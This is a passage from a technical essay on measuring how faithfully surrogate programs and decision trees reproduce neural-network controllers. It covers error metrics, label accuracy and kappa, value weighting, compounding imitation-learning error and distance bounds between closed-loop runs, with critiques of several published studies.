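The MASE works less well for surrogates of controllers, because the average change from one step to the next depends on the length of the time step. In the following example, the controller's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, and the surrogate's output is always 0.05 too high. The actuator accepts signals from −1 to 1.

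| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAE / actuator range | 0.05 / 2 | 0.025 |
| MAE / observed range | 0.05 / 1 | 0.05 |
| MAE / interquartile range | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.10 |
| MAE / standard deviation | 0.05 / 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Relative absolute error | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.20 |
| R² | 1 − 0.0025 / 0.085 | 0.97 |
| Fit percentage | 100 × (1 − 0.05 / 0.29) | 83% |
| MASE | 0.05 / 0.01 | 5 |

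Recording only every second step would double the average change to 0.02 and halve the MASE to 2.5, while the other results would stay almost the same. The MASE of 5 also looks worse than it is, because it compares the surrogate with repeating the controller's previous output. That baseline is very accurate when the signal changes slowly, but a surrogate that replaces the controller has no previous output to repeat.

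Any measure of this kind is only as demanding as its baseline. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes papers at leading machine-learning conferences, some of them prize-winning, for comparing new methods with inadequate baselines, such as forecasts that ignore seasonality in seasonal data. For a decision tree or a small network that imitates a controller, a constant is an easy baseline to beat, and a fitted linear formula is a harder one.

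### Synthify's errors and the constant baseline

On a scale from 0 to 1, Shi and colleagues report these errors:

| System | Normalised MAE |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.31 |
| Pendulum | 0.14 |
| Quadcopter | 0.10 |
| Self-Driving | 0.07 |
| Lane Keeping | 0.22 |
| 4-Car Platoon | 0.11 |
| 8-Car Platoon | 0.18 |
| Oscillator | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.19 |

They conclude that the programs' outputs differ from the controllers' by "only 19%", which they consider acceptable in light of two earlier studies. But the 19% is a share of the output range, so on a steering scale from −10 to 10 it amounts to 3.8. If the controller usually outputs about 1 in either direction, an average error of 3.8 is nearly four times the size of a typical output.

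A surrogate that ignores the state and always outputs the controller's median is a useful test of the figure, because no other constant has a lower MAE. Its error depends on how the controller's outputs are distributed between 0 and 1:

| Controller's outputs on the 0 to 1 scale | MAE of the median | 0.19 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 0 and half at 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.76 |
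| Bell-shaped around 0.5, standard deviation 1/6 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| At 0.5 for 90% of steps, otherwise at 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 3.8 |

With the first two distributions, a program with an MAE of 0.19 is closer to the controller than the constant is, but with the other two, the constant is closer. Shi and colleagues do not report the distributions, so their average does not show whether the programs copy the controllers better than a constant would.

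The individual results allow somewhat firmer conclusions if each program and its controller share a scale. An output between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.5 from the middle, so a constant output of 0.5 has an MAE of at most 0.5. The Oscillator's program, with an MAE of 0.40, beats this constant only if the controller's outputs are on average less than 0.10 from an extreme. A controller that switches between full power in opposite directions would meet this condition, but one that makes small corrections would not. For CartPole, the outputs would have to be within 0.19 of an extreme on average. The self-driving program's MAE of 0.07 is more reassuring, since it is lower than that of a constant output at the median for every distribution in the table except the last.

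If a program has a larger MAE than a constant output, its MAE provides no evidence that it has learned how the controller responds to the state. The program may still be a better replacement for the controller than the constant, because a constant push cannot balance a pole, while the program may push in the right direction whenever the pole starts to fall.

Converting a normalised error back into the original units requires knowing the range. If 0 and 1 stand for the regulator's limits of −10 and 10, the self-driving program's 0.07 corresponds to 0.07 × 20 = 1.4. But the outputs may have covered much less than that range. If the formula in the example program that Shi and colleagues print takes the heading in radians, its output stays between −1.22 and 0.68 while the car is within its safety limits. An average error of 1.4 would then be larger than any signal the program gives in that region.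 If 0 and 1 instead stand for −1.22 and 0.68, the error is 0.07 × 1.9 = 0.13. The two readings differ by a factor of about ten, and Shi and colleagues specify neither the range behind the scale nor the unit of the angle.

### One scale for both models, or one each

Shi and colleagues write that they normalised the outputs of "both the AI controllers and the proxy programs" to the range 0 to 1, but they do not state how they set the minimum and maximum. They could have used one range covering the outputs of both models, a separate range for each model, or fixed limits. They seem unlikely to have used only the controller's observed range, because the program's outputs could then fall below 0 or above 1.

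Separate ranges would be a serious flaw, because they remove any constant offset and any error of gain, which is the factor by which a surrogate's output is too strong or too weak. Take a controller whose output u runs from a to b, and a surrogate that outputs 0.5u + 3. The surrogate's own minimum and maximum are 0.5a + 3 and 0.5b + 3, so its rescaled output is

((0.5u + 3) − (0.5a + 3)) / ((0.5b + 3) − (0.5a + 3)) = (u − a) / (b − a)

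This equals the controller's rescaled output, so the normalised MAE is zero. But if u is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the surrogate's raw outputs lie between 2.5 and 3.5, and the raw MAE is 3. Dividing that by the controller's range of 2 gives 1.5, and dividing it by the combined range from −1 to 3.5 gives 0.67.

Such errors can make a plant unsafe. In the plant used earlier to compare three surrogates, the state x followed the rule next x = 1.1x + u, the controller's output was u = −0.6x, and the safety limit was 0.5. A surrogate with half the gain and an offset of 3 changes the rule to next x = 0.8x + 3, and x settles at 15. A surrogate with a tenth of the gain and no offset (u = −0.06x) also has zero error on separate scales, but it changes the rule to next x = 1.04x, so any deviation grows by 4% per step.

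Separate scales can also produce a large error when the surrogate is almost exact. Suppose a surrogate matches a controller exactly at 999 of 1,000 steps and outputs 10 at the other, while the controller's outputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The surrogate's own range runs from −1 to 10, so nearly all its rescaled outputs fall in the bottom fifth of the scale. The normalised MAE is about 0.41, slightly more than the Oscillator's 0.40. With any of the shared ranges described above, it would be below 0.01. Without knowing how Shi and colleagues set the scale, one cannot rule out that some of their errors are too high for this reason, or too low because rescaling removed differences in gain and offset.

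### Controllers with several outputs

Half of Synthify's systems have more than one control signal, so an evaluator must decide whether to scale each signal separately. Suppose a controller has one signal between −10 and 10 and another between −0.1 and 0.1. A surrogate copies the first perfectly but is off by 0.1 on average in the second, which is half that signal's range. Dividing both errors by 20, the first signal's range, and averaging them gives 0.0025. Dividing each error by its own signal's range gives 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25, a hundred times as much.

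Scaling each signal by its own range keeps the larger one from dominating the smaller, but it assumes that both matter equally to the plant. A scaled error of 0.25 overstates the problem if the second signal makes only a fine adjustment, and may understate it if that signal controls the brakes.

Averaging over systems also requires a choice of weights. Synthify's mean of 0.19 gives the Pendulum, which has one signal, the same weight as the 8-Car Platoon, which has eight. Weighting all 20 signals equally gives 0.19 too, assuming each system's MAE is a plain average over its signals. The choice of weights therefore makes little difference to the mean here, even though the systems' errors range from 0.07 to 0.40.

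## Label accuracy for discrete actions, and its counterpart for continuous outputs

MAE only makes sense if the difference between two outputs is meaningful. This is true of steering angles, but many controllers choose from a short list of actions. The drones in Farooq and Iqbal's study can stay where they are or move up, down, left or right. If these actions are numbered 0 to 4 in that order, a surrogate that moves up instead of staying put has an error of 1, and one that moves right has an error of 4. Neither number reflects how bad the mistake is, and renumbering the actions could change both.

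Label accuracy, the usual measure for discrete actions, is the share of states in which the surrogate and the controller choose the same action. Fidelity for classifiers is measured the same way, but over test cases instead of states. Shi and colleagues cite the use of label accuracy in *Tree ensemble property verification from a testing perspective* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2021), a study of models that combine many decision trees. They rejected it for Synthify because their controllers' outputs are continuous. Two continuous outputs almost never match exactly, so an excellent surrogate and a useless one could both score close to zero.

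### Decision trees that copy discrete controllers

Dahlin and colleagues measured label accuracy for the underpowered car in the valley, whose controller can push left, push right or do nothing. They divided the ranges of position and velocity into 100 steps each and compared the network's action with each tree's in all 10,000 states. Ordinary trees agreed with the network more often with each added level of depth, from two to nine. "Soft" trees, which combine all the state variables at each branch instead of comparing one with a threshold, agreed most often at depth five. Deeper ones seemed to overfit the training data.

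Dahlin and colleagues' other measure of fidelity, the normalised difference in return from 400 starting states, did not improve as the ordinary trees grew deeper. Besides the different divisor for each tree, this may be because some of the deepest trees did slightly better than the network. The differences are squared, so doing better than the network increases the error just as doing worse does. They concluded that label accuracy better predicted how well the trees performed.

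A grid gives every state the same weight, even those the plant never reaches. In CartPole, each run starts with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero, but the grid included cart positions up to 2.4 from the centre and pole angles up to 12°. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that this may be why neither measure clearly tracked the performance of the soft trees.

A racing game whose controller sees 96 × 96 pixel images has too many possible states to cover with a grid, so Dahlin and colleagues held back a tenth of the recorded frames for testing. They also tried kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing a new image with stored examples. The best of these agreed with the network on every test frame and drove as well as it did, but those with accuracy up to about 60% were practically unusable.

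Even perfect agreement leaves some doubt when the test set is small. For the oval track, Dahlin and colleagues recorded 2,310 frames, so the test set had about 231. If the frames were independent, zero disagreements in 231 would fit a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. Frames from the same few runs resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

An exact copy avoids the problem. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert certain networks with discrete outputs into soft trees that choose the same action in every possible state. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for the car in the valley and twice as fast for CartPole. The researchers write that finding good metrics for the quality of an approximate copy is "itself an open problem".

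Farooq and Iqbal trained their trees, which are approximate copies, on 100,000 state-action pairs and tested them on another 20,000. The 97.9% agreement (± 1.2 percentage points) is for teams of five drones and trees 15 levels deep. Agreement was 91.2% at depth 10 and 98.3% at depth 20. The choice of inputs mattered more than depth. Trees given only the drones' 14 raw observations reached 78.2% agreement, and the rest came from adding hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target.

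The controller also affects the score. Farooq and Iqbal's drones send each other messages from a fixed set of 128 symbols. When they applied the same method to two kinds of controller that exchange continuous messages, agreement was only 86.3% and 84.7%, although those controllers did the task about as well as the one with fixed symbols. A low label accuracy may therefore reflect a controller that is hard to copy with a tree rather than a badly fitted tree.

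At 97.9% agreement, the tree and the network disagree in 420 of the 20,000 test states. In a run of 200 steps, that is about four disagreements per drone. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound from this rate:

failure probability with the network ≤ failure probability with the tree + H × ε

H is the number of steps, and ε is the share of states in which the two disagree. The trees' collision probability is 0.3%, so the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal point out that a bound above 1 places no limit on the network's collision probability. For the bound to guarantee their 1% limit on collisions, ε would have to be at most 0.0035%, or one disagreement in about 29,000 states. Their test set was too small to establish such a low rate.

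In their simulations of the networks, the safety figures they compared closely matched those for the trees, but the probability of capturing all targets in time was 48.2%, compared with 43.8% for the trees. They attribute this contrast to where the trees and networks disagreed. Of all disagreements, 68% were in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range, and only 7% were within a distance of 2 from another drone.

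The 7% is reassuring only if such close encounters are fairly common. It amounts to about 29 of the 420 disagreements in the test set. If close encounters made up 7% of the states, the trees were as accurate there as elsewhere. If they made up 1%, or 200 states, the trees chose a different action in about 15% of them. Farooq and Iqbal do not report what share of the states were close encounters.

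### When one action dominates

The unusable kernel machines' 60% accuracy is not necessarily good, even with 12 actions to choose from. If the network chose one action in 60% of the frames, a surrogate that always chose that action would also score 60%.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) shows how a common action can dominate the average. The paper tests networks that watch dashboard videos and predict whether the driver will accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. It compares them with a human driver instead of a neural controller, but the calculation is the same. One network was right in 78.0% of all cases and 90.0% of those where the driver went straight, but only 32.4% of turns. The best network was right in 83.3% of all cases and 50.7% of turns. The two networks therefore differed by 5.3 percentage points overall and 18.3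 in turns.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic originally meant for comparing two human raters, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both models chose actions at random, each with its usual frequencies. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose a controller brakes in 50 of 1,000 states. A surrogate that never brakes has a label accuracy of 95%. Chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. Another surrogate brakes in 40 of those 50 states and in 40 where the controller does not. It disagrees with the controller in 10 + 40 = 50 states, so its label accuracy is also 95%. Chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.878, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) / 0.122 = 0.59.

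Farooq and Iqbal do not report how often their drones chose each action, so kappa for their trees can only be estimated from their other results. A tree that always chose the most common action would be right as often as that action occurred. The trees given only raw observations reached 78.2%, so the most common action probably made up no more than about 78% of the states. At that limit, if one other action made up the rest, chance agreement would be 0.66 and kappa 0.94. If all five actions were equally common, chance agreement would be 0.20 and kappa 0.97. A dominant action is therefore unlikely to explain the high agreement.

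Kappa doesn't show which action the surrogate gets wrong. If the surrogate and the controller in the braking example swap roles, so that the surrogate brakes less often than the controller, kappa is still 0.59. A separate accuracy for each action would show the difference, because the original surrogate brakes in 80% of the cases where the controller does, and the swapped one in only 50%.

### Weighting disagreements by their cost

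Label accuracy also treats every disagreement as equally serious. On an empty road, steering slightly left instead of straight may have no consequences, but the same mistake next to a wall may cause a crash. Codevilla and colleagues tried weighting each prediction by the car's speed, since mistakes do more harm at high speed. The weighting reduced the overall difference between the two networks from 5.3 percentage points to 2.9, even though one was much worse in turns.

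Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, take the weights from the controller's own estimates of how much the choice of action matters. Many reinforcement-learning methods produce a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the controller afterwards. V(s) is the return from following the controller from state s onward. If a tree chooses action a instead of the controller's action, it loses V(s) − Q(s, a) in expected return. Bastani and colleagues prove that the total return a tree loses over a run of T steps equals T times the average of this loss over the states the tree visits.

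Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the current tree, records the states it reaches and looks up the network's action in each. It adds these examples to those from earlier rounds, draws a new training sample from the collection and fits the next tree to it. After a set number of rounds it keeps the tree that performs best. As *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to teams of agents, gives it, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

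w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the value lost by taking the worst action in that state. If every action leads to nearly the same return, the weight is close to zero and VIPER rarely trains on the state. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger, an earlier method that uses only the network's choice of action. It also finds that VIPER's trees could be better for their size.

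VIPER uses the weights for training, but they can also be used to weight label accuracy. Suppose 990 of 1,000 states have a weight of 0.1, and the 10 critical states have a weight of 10. The weights add up to 99 + 100 = 199. A surrogate that differs from the controller in 10 states has a label accuracy of 99%. Its weighted accuracy is 99.5% if all 10 are low-weight states, but 49.7% if they are the critical ones.

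With more than two actions, the weight can exaggerate how bad a mistake is. If braking has a value of 10, coasting 9.5 and accelerating 0, the state's weight is 10. A tree that coasts instead of braking loses only 0.5 but gets the same penalty as one that accelerates. A tester who has the Q-values can avoid this by weighting each mistake by V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the surrogate chose.

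When a controller has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability with which the network chooses each action. If the probabilities of two actions are 0.98 and 0.02, their logarithms differ by 3.9; if they are 0.55 and 0.45, the difference is only 0.2. The difference may measure how strongly the network prefers an action more than how much a mistake would reduce performance.

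Value also depends on the reward, which may not reflect safety. Farooq and Iqbal's drones earned 100 points for capturing all targets and lost one point per collision. Weights based on this reward would treat a failed mission as far more important than a crash. A controller may also crash because its Q-values don't reflect the danger in some state. The weight there is low, so VIPER rarely trains on that state and the tree may not copy the fatal action, in which case the crash is a missed failure.

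### Turning continuous outputs into labels

One can calculate label accuracy for continuous outputs by first dividing them into classes, such as left and right. But the result may contradict MAE. For example, if the classes are split at zero and the controller always outputs 0.01 while the surrogate outputs −0.01, the MAE is only 0.02, but label accuracy is zero because the outputs are in different classes. If the outputs are always 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the MAE is 0.8, but label accuracy is 100% because both are in the same class.

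Which measure is more informative depends on how the plant uses the signal. If a motor pushes at full power in the direction of the signal's sign, 0.01 and −0.01 have opposite effects, while 0.1 and 0.9 have the same effect. If the force is proportional to the signal, 0.01 and −0.01 have almost the same effect, while 0.9 produces nine times as much force as 0.1.

Codevilla and colleagues use a threshold σ to give small signals their own class. An output below −σ counts as left, one of σ or more as right, and any other output as straight. Their quantised classification error is the share of samples in which the two outputs fall into different classes. With σ = 0.05, outputs of 0.01 and −0.01 both count as straight. But there are now two boundaries, at −0.05 and 0.05, so outputs of 0.04 and 0.06 fall into different classes.

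Their thresholded relative error has no fixed classes. It is the share of samples for which

|â − a| ≥ α|a|

where a is the reference output, â is the model's and α is the permitted relative error. With α = 0.1, an error of 0.05 is acceptable if the reference output is 0.9, but not if it is 0.1. Codevilla and colleagues reason that small discrepancies matter less when the steering signal is large.

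| Controller | Surrogate | Absolute error | Same side of zero? | Same class, σ = 0.05? | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | no | yes | no |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | yes | no | no |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes | yes | yes |

The relative measure is very strict near zero. If the reference output is zero, the formula counts even a perfect match as an error, because an error of 0 meets the threshold of 0. The networks for which Codevilla and colleagues list results at α = 0.1 had thresholded relative errors between 0.89 and 0.99, so nearly all their predictions were off by at least 10%. Even so, both measures correlated more strongly with driving success than mean squared error did.

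### Tolerance accuracy and its relation to MAE

Tolerance accuracy adapts label accuracy to continuous outputs without dividing them into classes. It is the share of states in which the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance τ:

A(τ) = (number of states where |dᵢ| ≤ τ) / (number of states compared)

The result depends on τ, and often no value is obviously right. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, therefore plot the tolerance on the horizontal axis and the share of errors within it on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the share of exact matches and reaches 100% at the largest error.

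For errors between 0 and 1, MAE is exactly the area above this curve. An error of 0.3 exceeds every tolerance below 0.3 and none above it, so it adds a strip of length 0.3 to the area. Each of the N errors contributes a strip of height 1/N, and together they give

MAE = ∫₀¹ (1 − A(τ)) dτ

Bi and Bennett call the area a biased estimate of the expected error, which is the average over all possible cases. The area equals the MAE of the recorded errors if the plot extends to the largest one. A plot that stops earlier leaves out part of the area.

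Label accuracy can be read off the same curve. If a controller has two actions, coded 0 and 1, every error is either 0 or 1, so the curve stays flat at the label accuracy until it jumps to 100% at a tolerance of 1. The area above the curve, which equals the MAE, is then 1 − label accuracy, so an MAE of 0.19 is equivalent to a label accuracy of 81%.

With continuous outputs, very different curves can have the same area above them. Suppose surrogate A's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The region above its curve is a triangle whose area, 0.38 / 2 = 0.19, is its MAE. Surrogate B has an error of 0.05 in 80% of states and 0.75 in the other 20%, so its MAE is also 0.19 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75).

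| Tolerance | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 53% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 79% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

At a tolerance of 0.10, B seems about three times as good as A. At 0.40, A is always within the tolerance, while B is outside it in one state out of five. If the plant can recover from any error up to 0.40, A is the safer choice, but someone who reported only the tolerance accuracy at 0.10 would pick B. The full curve shows the results at both tolerances. Like MAE, it ignores the sign and order of the errors, so it cannot show whether B's large errors occur one at a time or in a row.

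The MAE alone still limits the curve. The share of errors above a tolerance τ is at most MAE/τ, because otherwise those errors alone would bring the average above the MAE. When the MAE exceeds τ, the share is at least (MAE − τ)/(1 − τ), because the remaining errors are at most τ and no error can exceed 1.

Synthify's self-driving program has a normalised MAE of 0.07, so at most 14% of its errors can be above 0.5, but the share above 0.05 could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%. For the Oscillator, the MAE is 0.40, so up to 80% of the errors could be above 0.5. Shi and colleagues could have plotted the share of errors above every threshold from the errors they averaged, without running any more simulations.

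## How output error becomes a difference in the plant's behaviour

A safety specification limits the plant's state, but a plot of error sizes shows only the errors in the surrogate's outputs. To determine how those errors change the state, a tester has to trace them through the closed loop.

### How a small error leads to unfamiliar states

Take again the plant with next x = 1.1x + u, the controller u = −0.6x and the safety limit of 0.5. If a run starts at x = 0, the controller keeps it there, so a recording of the run contains only the state 0 and the output 0. Suppose someone fits a surrogate to this recording and ends up with a program that always outputs 0.01. Its maximum error on the recorded states is 0.01. With the surrogate in the loop, the run looks like this:

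| Step | x | Controller's output at this x | Surrogate's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.006 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 0.51 | −0.31 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 11.6 | −7.0 | 0.01 | 7.0 |

The first error moves x to 0.01, where the controller would output −0.006 to push x back. The recording contained no such state, so the surrogate never learned this correction. Its error is now 0.016, which moves x further from the recorded states and makes the next error larger. At step 19 the plant crosses the safety limit, which it would not have done under the controller.

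A surrogate that outputs −0.6x + 0.01 has exactly the same error on the recording. But it responds to x as the controller does, so the plant settles at 0.02 and stays safe. No measure of output error could distinguish the two surrogates on these recorded states. Data from runs that start between −0.4 and 0.4 would distinguish them.

### Error growth in imitation learning

Imitation learning is the field that studies how to train a model, the learner, from examples of an expert's behaviour. The learner corresponds to the surrogate and the expert to the controller. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

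cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

T is the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can raise the cost of every later step. The probability that the learner has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. After a mistake, it may be in unfamiliar states and incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding tε over all T steps gives roughly T²ε/2, which is within the bound. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 40, compared with at most 0.2 if mistakes had no after-effects.

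Ross and Bagnell's bound is a worst case, but in some examples the cost does grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. If it is given its own previous prediction instead, their formula gives an average of 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

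The extra cost can grow more slowly if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the largest extra cost of taking one wrong action and then following the expert. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is at most uTε if ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. If the expert can get the plant back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

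Farooq and Iqbal's bound for the drones also multiplies the disagreement rate ε by the number of steps H only once. They bound the probability of failure, and a run counts as at most one failure, however many bad steps follow the first mistake. Until the tree and the network first disagree, their runs are identical, and the chance that they disagree at all in H steps is at most Hε.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to get a low error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. Like VIPER, it runs each learner, adds the states reached and the expert's choices there to a growing collection of examples, and fits the next learner, but it doesn't weight the states by importance. In early rounds the expert can choose some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the collection with irrelevant states. One round would be enough for the surrogate that always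 outputs 0.01. Its run would add the states 0.01, 0.021 and so on, with the controller's output for each, and a linear fit would give the factor of −0.6.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one learner's error on the states it visits is close to the error of the best single model for all the collected examples. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss function. Even the best model may still be poor. For example, if the surrogate is linear and the controller's response is strongly curved, DAgger can only find a reasonable compromise. A neural controller is a convenient expert for this method because its output can be computed for any state, but each evaluation uses some of the computing time that the surrogate is supposed to save.

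The growth can also disappear when the learner sees only recordings. Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that longer runs need not make imitation any worse if the learner minimises the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the expert's action (discussed in Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*). The log-losses of the steps add up to the log-loss of the whole run, so a low total means the learner gives a high probability to the expert's entire sequence of actions.

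This result and Ross and Bagnell's both require the learner to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is impossible in general for continuous outputs. From n exact samples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, a learner can predict other values with an error of about 1/n, but in the worst case the probability that a prediction is exactly right is zero. Label accuracy failed for Synthify's continuous controllers for the same reason.

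For continuous outputs, they prove that errors can grow exponentially even if the plant is stable. In the problems they construct, disturbances die out quickly both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The expert's output is a smooth function of the state. The learner has only recordings of the expert, doesn't know the plant's equations, and must also produce a smooth function of the current state (random noise is allowed if it doesn't depend on the state). A learner can achieve a small error on the expert's states, but in the worst case its extra cost in the loop is at least proportional to

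1.05ᴴ × (error achievable on the expert's states)

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner is. H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other plant. The recordings aren't enough to determine which plant the learner faces. Any smooth learner that copies the experts well destabilises one of the plants, whereas always outputting zero would be stable on both but would copy either expert poorly. In a simulation of such a plant, a network trained on squared error drifted increasingly off course. Zero output and random noise both caused larger deviations at first, but these didn't accumulate, and both eventually did better than every trained learner. A surrogate can therefore match the controller on recorded states more closely than a constant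 output does, and still control the plant less well.

Simchowitz and colleagues also describe conditions that prevent this growth in error. If the plant's equations are known, one can restrict the choice to learners that keep the plant stable. If the recordings are varied enough, simple fitting works. In their examples, learners that output several actions at a time can also avoid the problem. A tester who builds a surrogate for a neural controller usually has the controller and a simulator of the plant, so the exponential result mainly concerns surrogates fitted to a fixed set of logs.

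### A bound on the distance between two runs

A tester who knows how strongly the controller corrects disturbances can calculate how far the surrogate's errors can move the plant. Let xₜ be the plant's state at step t with the controller in the loop, and yₜ the state with the surrogate, with both runs starting from the same state. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- With the controller in the loop, the distance between any two states shrinks by at least a factor λ at each step, where λ is less than 1.
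- Changing the control signal by some amount changes the next state by at most b times that amount.
- The surrogate's output differs from the controller's by at most ε in every state yₜ that the surrogate visits.

Call the distance between the runs Dₜ. Now imagine that the controller took over from the surrogate for one step, starting at yₜ. The resulting state would be at most λDₜ from xₜ₊₁, because the controller shrinks differences. It would be at most bε from yₜ₊₁, because only the control signal differs. Together these give

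Dₜ₊₁ ≤ λDₜ + bε

Since D₀ = 0, D₁ is at most bε, D₂ at most bε(1 + λ), and D₃ at most bε(1 + λ + λ²). The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), so at every step

Dₜ ≤ bε / (1 − λ)

With b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 for λ = 0.5 and 5 for λ = 0.99. The constant error in the earlier comparison of three surrogates pushed the plant to exactly 0.1, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If λ is 1 or more, the final formula no longer applies, but one can still add up the steps:

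| λ | Largest distance after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 0.63 | 10 | 17,000 |

An output error that is harmless with one controller can therefore be useless as evidence of the plant's behaviour with another. The last four rows differ little over ten steps, so a short test run can easily miss the problem.

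The bound uses the maximum error, and MAE is a poor substitute for it. If eₜ is the size of the error at step t, the distance is at most

Dₜ ≤ b(eₜ₋₁ + λeₜ₋₂ + λ²eₜ₋₃ + …)

With λ = 0.5, an error from ten steps earlier has almost no influence, but with λ = 0.99 about 90% of its effect remains. MAE limits only the unweighted sum of the absolute errors, which equals the MAE times the number of steps. For an MAE of 0.05 over 200 steps and b = 1, the distance is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 10, because all the error could fall on a single step.

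The error must also be measured on the surrogate's own run. For the surrogate that always outputs 0.01, the maximum error on the controller's run is 0.01. With λ = 0.5, the formula would then limit the distance to 0.02, but x reaches 11.6 after 50 steps. The errors on the surrogate's own run reach about 7, which gives a correct bound of 14.

Errors from the controller's run can be used if the surrogate, rather than the controller, shrinks differences by a factor λ in the loop. Supposing that the surrogate takes over for one step from xₜ, the same reasoning gives the same formula, but ε is now the maximum error on the states the controller visits. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for costs. This version is practical when the surrogate is a linear formula and the plant's equations are simple, because λ is then much easier to calculate than for a neural network. It doesn't apply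 to the surrogate that always outputs 0.01, because differences grow by 10% per step with that surrogate.

In many plants, some differences don't shrink at every step. Two pendulums with the same angle but different velocities first move apart in angle, even if a good controller later brings both upright. Simchowitz and colleagues allow for this with a constant C of at least 1. A one-unit difference in the control signal may cause a difference of up to Cρᵏ in the state k steps after its first effect, where ρ is less than 1. The bound then becomes Cε/(1 − ρ), with b included in C.

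The main difficulty for a tester is that λ, or C and ρ, are not known in advance for a neural controller. The tester can estimate them by starting pairs of simulated runs close together and measuring how quickly they converge, but may miss the worst pair. The assumption that nearby runs converge is also least likely to hold where the controller fails. Near the point where a controller can barely save a falling pole, two almost identical starts can end with one pole upright and the other on the ground. The bound is therefore more useful for confirming that safe runs are safe than for predicting where failures occur.

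### From distance to safety verdict

The distance between two runs also limits how much their robustness values can differ. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define this distance as the largest distance between the runs' states at any one time. They prove that if a run has a robustness value of r, every run less than |r| away from it gets the same verdict. One of their examples is the curve sin t + sin 2t, which peaks at about 1.76. If a specification requires a signal to stay between −2 and 2, the curve satisfies it by a margin of about 0.24, and every signal that stays within that margin of the curve also satisfies it.

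Their definition also implies that the robustness values of two runs differ by at most D. For each limit in the specification, the robustness value at a given time is the distance from the state to the boundary of the permitted set, negative if the state is outside. Moving the state by D changes this distance by at most D. "Always" and "and" take the smallest of these values, while "eventually" and "or" take the largest. If each value changes by at most D, so do the smallest and the largest.

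With D = 0.1, a tester can draw the following conclusions:

| Robustness value with the surrogate | Possible values with the controller | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.35 to −0.15 | the failure is genuine |
| −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 | the failure may be spurious |
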